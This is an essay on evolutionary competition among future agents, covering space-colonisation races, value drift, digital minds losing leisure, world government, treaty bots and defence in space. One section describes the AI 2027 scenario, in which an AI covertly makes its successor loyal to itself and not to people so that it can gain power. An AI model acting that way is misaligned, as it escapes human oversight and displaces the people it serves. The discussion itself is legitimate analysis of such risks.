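Some people expect that agents with goals beyond expansion could colonise space almost as fast as agents that want only to expand. A self-replicating ship would have to carry enormous amounts of information about navigation and manufacturing. Instructions to build happy societies later might add a billionth to that information. Since the ship also has engines, shielding and machinery, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After a journey of 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

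The ship could carry even less if its only instruction were to obey later messages from home. The expansion of the universe limits how far any ship can go, so the tiny difference in speed would never have time to become decisive.

This is a strong reply to the claim that caring about something besides expansion is a handicap in itself. But the reply assumes that the goal is a short, separate set of instructions. If the goal is instead spread through the ship's whole mind, as it might be in a neural network, each redesign for speed could require a new check that the goal is intact. The plan also requires enough self-control to race for billions of years and then stop, though it might be easier to build that self-control into a machine than for a person to learn it.

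### Could competition remove consciousness and leisure?

Competition could change digital minds quickly because their owners could copy and modify them easily. Assadi suggests that they might become more focused and more committed to their work. They might enjoy it more or be more afraid of doing badly. Digital minds might lose any feature that did not help them compete, just as whales lost their feet. Assadi credits Bostrom with an extreme version of this scenario, in which digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness has no economic use.

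Leisure would probably disappear sooner. Suppose a digital worker earns 100 units a day if it never rests, and its computer costs 95 a day to rent. A worker that spends a tenth of its time on hobbies earns 90, so it can't pay the rent and loses the competition even though it still cares about its hobbies.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of emulated workers. In such a society, employers could change the population's values by choosing whom to copy. If they made a thousand copies of a woman who lived for her work and none of her colleague who would rather paint, most workers would soon share her values. This selection between existing values would happen even if every copy kept its original's goals perfectly.

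Whether this ruins the future depends on who owns the results of the work. The merchant who wants a theatre can send out ships run by machines that feel nothing and have no interest in plays. If the profits return to her, she can still build the theatre and fill it with people who enjoy it. An economy of unconscious workers could pay for a great deal of conscious life if the agents who control its income want that.

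Tolerance of goal drift matters more if the workers inherit the business. A founder who hands it to the most productive mind available, without checking what that mind wants, may leave everything to a successor with no interest in theatres. Checking may mean choosing a less productive successor. Competition for work is therefore the main reason conscious workers disappear, but careless succession could also leave nobody who wants to pay for consciousness.

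### What if the successor is loyal to the wrong predecessor?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI designs its successor to be loyal to the older AI instead of to people. People give up control over what comes next, so the race displaces human values, but the AI that displaces them preserves its own goals in its successor.

People in a race may behave like drift-tolerant agents, even though they care what their successors value, because a rival will get ahead if they stop to check the AI that designs the next system. But that AI has every reason to make sure that its own successor serves its goals.

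The AI may also have an easier task than people would. It could build a successor that protects it and follows its later instructions, then work out exactly what it wants once it is safe. This would still require a way to make the successor loyal. If the AI found one, drift tolerance would explain how it gained power but not how it kept it.

### Which races could an agreement end?

Some races are wasteful for everyone in them. Suppose that A and B each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which is empty. Each can burn some of its resources to seize territory, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much they burn. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

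0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

galaxies. The best response for each is to burn a quarter of a galaxy if the other does. They then share the second galaxy equally, and each ends up with 0.75 galaxies. If they had agreed to divide it without racing, each would have had one whole galaxy.

Both sides want such an agreement, whatever they plan to do with their galaxies. They may still fail to reach it because neither trusts the other to keep it. Arms races are similar, since both countries might prefer smaller arsenals but neither wants to disarm alone. Better ways to make and check promises would help in both cases.

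Suppose B has the locust-like values introduced earlier. B burns its whole half-galaxy because burning it is part of what B wants. A's best response in a single round is to burn about 0.21 galaxies. A then gets only 29% of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.59 galaxies in all. A could get half of the second galaxy by burning its whole half-galaxy too, but it would then have only 0.5 galaxies.

If the race continued for one new galaxy after another, and A always did what was best for the current round, B would take 71% of the second galaxy, 84% of the third and 92% of the fourth. A would never have more than about 0.62 galaxies. A patient agent would burn more at the start to compete for later galaxies, but this would make it behave more and more like B.

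B has no reason to sign a treaty against burning, and A can't appeal to a shared wish to avoid waste. But A might persuade B to respect a border, if B thought that fighting over it would slow its growth elsewhere.

B's advantage in this example doesn't come from tolerating drift, since neither A nor B spends anything on successors. A locust-like agent might even have to preserve its goals carefully, because a successor that stopped to enjoy a galaxy would no longer serve them. Value drift could still produce such agents, if agents that had long pursued growth as a means began to want it for its own sake. Most might be only partly locust-like at first, wanting growth a little more than their ancestors did.

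### How much would extra speed be worth?

It isn't clear that colonists would gain much by burning whole galaxies. Near the speed of light, a ship needs far more energy to go slightly faster. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and gets the ship to a star 1,000 light years away nine years sooner. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves less than one year. If a civilisation can send enough fast ships with a tiny fraction of its resources, an agent that wants to keep its galaxies can race almost as well as one that burns them.

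Others reply that colonists could use the extra energy to send more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones. If ships can travel only a limited distance before stopping, each new colony would also have nearby targets that it could win by burning more energy. The outcome depends on technology that nobody has designed, so the galaxy example shows how an advantage could arise but gives little indication of its size.

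### What if one side minds disaster less?

An agent may also lose a race because it cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than its rival does. Suppose A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and either other outcome at 0. A can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying both. If A passes, B can press a similar button that favours B. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

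B would press its button, since a 60% chance of winning is better than 50% and B doesn't mind the destruction. That would leave A with an expected value of 1.2. Pressing its own button is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders before either side has taken a risk. A could copy B's actions, but the result would be worse by A's own values.

This advantage comes from recklessness and doesn't depend on what either agent's successors want. But a dynast could also be at a disadvantage, because its family line would end if both agents were destroyed. If it thought a rival's victory was better than extinction, it might surrender too.

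### Could a majority stop the race?

In the strategy-stealing argument, a majority keeps up with a minority by copying its strategy, but a majority can also stop the minority directly. If people who want to use galaxies control 99% of all resources and locust-like agents control 1%, the majority can refuse to trade with those agents, confiscate their ships or forbid anyone to create more such agents. A small competitive handicap wouldn't decide the outcome if the majority acted while it was still a majority.

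Coordination to stop such a race might have to start early. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups compete with little coordination. If people begin to colonise space with so little coordination, they may find it very hard to impose more later, because they could not recall ships that had already left at close to the speed of light.

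The majority would also have to know whom to stop, but the patient art-lover described earlier behaves just like its rival while both are expanding. Enforcing a ban on certain final values would therefore mean inspecting agents' values, as one would when checking a successor, and those agents have a reason to hide what they want. A limit on how many ships anyone may launch would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could count ships without knowing why their owners built them. But the limit would also restrict the agents the majority was trying to protect.

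### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many agents, or a strong advantage for defenders. Each could let a goal-preserving agent survive even if it were less efficient than its rivals.

A world government could ban practices that would otherwise give an advantage. For example, it could require every developer to check each new AI system, so that nobody gained by skipping the checks. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest. Assadi points out that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. If a future change in growth raised a country's share from 15% to 95%, that country might be able to defeat everyone else.

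But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

Agents can sometimes restrain competition without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones, and they enforced the rules themselves. Such an arrangement is easier when everyone can see who is breaking the rules, as the fishers could. Competitors probably couldn't see whether the design of an AI system broke an agreement.

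Technology might make agreements easier to enforce. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to carry out an agreement. Each rival would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the design. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much data it examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Before rivals can build a treaty bot, they may therefore have to solve part of the problem of checking a successor.

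If defense had the advantage over attack, agents could ignore their competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years after farmers had taken most good land elsewhere, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The islanders didn't need to out-compete the farmers or make a treaty with them.

Assadi uses the three conditions to estimate the minimum risk of an evolutionary future. This minimum is the chance that no world government arises, times the chance that strong coordination then fails too, times the chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. Someone who put these at 60%, 50% and 40% would get a minimum of 12%. Putting each at 21%, which means being 79% sure at every step that the condition would hold, would bring the minimum below 1%.

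The true risk could be higher, since a world government might choose not to restrain competition or might do it badly. The calculation also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If goal-preserving agents were as competitive as drift-tolerant ones, competition could continue without removing them, although it might still displace other things people value.

### Would space favour defenders?

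In an online discussion of locust-like values, one commenter put the chance that space would mostly favour defenders at perhaps 80%. Targets in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, the commenter reasoned, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of its resources. On that view, doing nothing about locust-like agents would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average.

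How safe a smaller civilisation is depends on the size of the defender's advantage. Suppose A holds 10% of all resources and B holds 90%. If an attacker needs 100 times as many resources as a defender, A can withstand everything B has by using 9% of its own resources for defence, which leaves 91% for its goals. If the attacker needs only ten times as many, A has to use 90% for defence and has 10% left. If the attacker needs only five times as many, A loses even if it uses all its resources for defence.

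The same commenter acknowledged the serious problem that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, because they would be too large to dodge an attack. A civilisation might then have to choose between productive structures and ones that can survive. Even defences that took few resources to build could force it to waste most of a star's energy.

Attackers might also start a chain reaction, such as one that makes stars explode or collapse into black holes. The worst possibility is vacuum decay, in which a change in the lowest energy state of space would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. Based on what better-informed people had said, the commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that a technological civilisation could cause it. Another participant objected that taking this possibility seriously seemed to contradict the expectation that defenders would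 have the advantage.

The commenter answered that vacuum decay gives nobody any territory, so it should be treated separately from conquest. The distinction is reasonable, but a civilisation needs protection from both. An agent with few resources and no fear of destruction could threaten everyone else with vacuum decay, and no local defence would help. Preventing this might require inspectors everywhere, so a world that was safe from conquest could still need a powerful government or a very strong treaty.

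These numbers are one person's guesses. Another participant asked for the reasons behind the 80%, and the exchange did not settle the question.

Even a very strong defensive advantage protects only what an agent already holds. While unclaimed galaxies remain, an agent that delays briefly can lose most of them to a faster rival. Once every galaxy has an owner who can defend it, growth rates no longer matter much, and an agent can take as long as it likes to check each successor. Defensive advantage would therefore preserve whatever shares the race had produced.

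### What would it take to hold values fixed?

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson says the only escape he can see from selection for reproduction is to stop or nearly stop evolution. He thinks this would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met others that were still expanding. A civilisation that clung to its old values in a changing universe might also decay, slowly falling further below what it could have achieved. Hanson doesn't think holding values fixed is worth this.

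His objection is strongest against a government that preserves values by preventing nearly all change. A government could instead allow new methods while checking that its successors kept the same final values, as the merchant changes her ports but not her plan for a theatre. This would be harder than banning all change, because the government would have to recognise which changes were safe. Assadi quotes a similar point about tyranny from the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even help it survive.

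Competition would continue under a world government. Hanson expects that if a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those good at influencing it. Under an autocrat, selection would favour those good at winning the autocrat's approval. Departments and AI systems within the government could similarly compete for budgets and authority. Over time, officials who were best at gaining power might replace those who cared most about the government's original purpose.

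But a ruler has some control over what internal competition rewards. Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future excludes competition that someone set up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers. A ruler could promote officials for passing audits and remove those who gained power in other ways. Its departments would also share an army and a legal system, so a small difference in efficiency would be less likely to destroy a department. The ruler would still need trustworthy auditors, and would occasionally have to replace them with others who shared its goals.

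Control of this kind could do great harm. To be sure that no dangerous rival appeared, a government might have to limit reproduction, exploration and research, and destroy new kinds of mind before they became powerful. People who support such a government usually imagine one with their own values and good judgement, but they might get an incompetent one, or a tyranny that nobody could leave. Even a well-meaning government could, like an old monopoly, keep out newcomers who would have done better.

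If a society's values have been drifting for decades, the ones it happens to hold when it becomes able to make them permanent may not deserve special protection from a world government. Some people conclude that the safest way to keep anything precious, such as open inquiry, is to make it part of a way of life that competes well. This would avoid the dangers of a world government, but it could save only values that help a society compete or barely hinder it.

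### Would a locust world be worthless?

How much control is justified depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Agents that consume the universe like locusts might be more interesting than the identical, unfeeling machines people usually imagine. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If they had to adapt to many different conditions, they might be as varied as the plants and animals in a rainforest.

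The agents might also be conscious. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, but it may come with any mind that can model itself and the world well enough. In that case, competition couldn't remove it without making them less capable. Pleasure seems less secure, because an agent could pursue its aims without enjoying them. Cooperation would survive where it was useful, but kindness to those who could offer nothing in return might not.

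Those who raise these possibilities don't generally conclude that people should allow the race. A locust world could also contain endless war and a great deal of suffering, much as nature does now, and its inhabitants might be conscious of little else.
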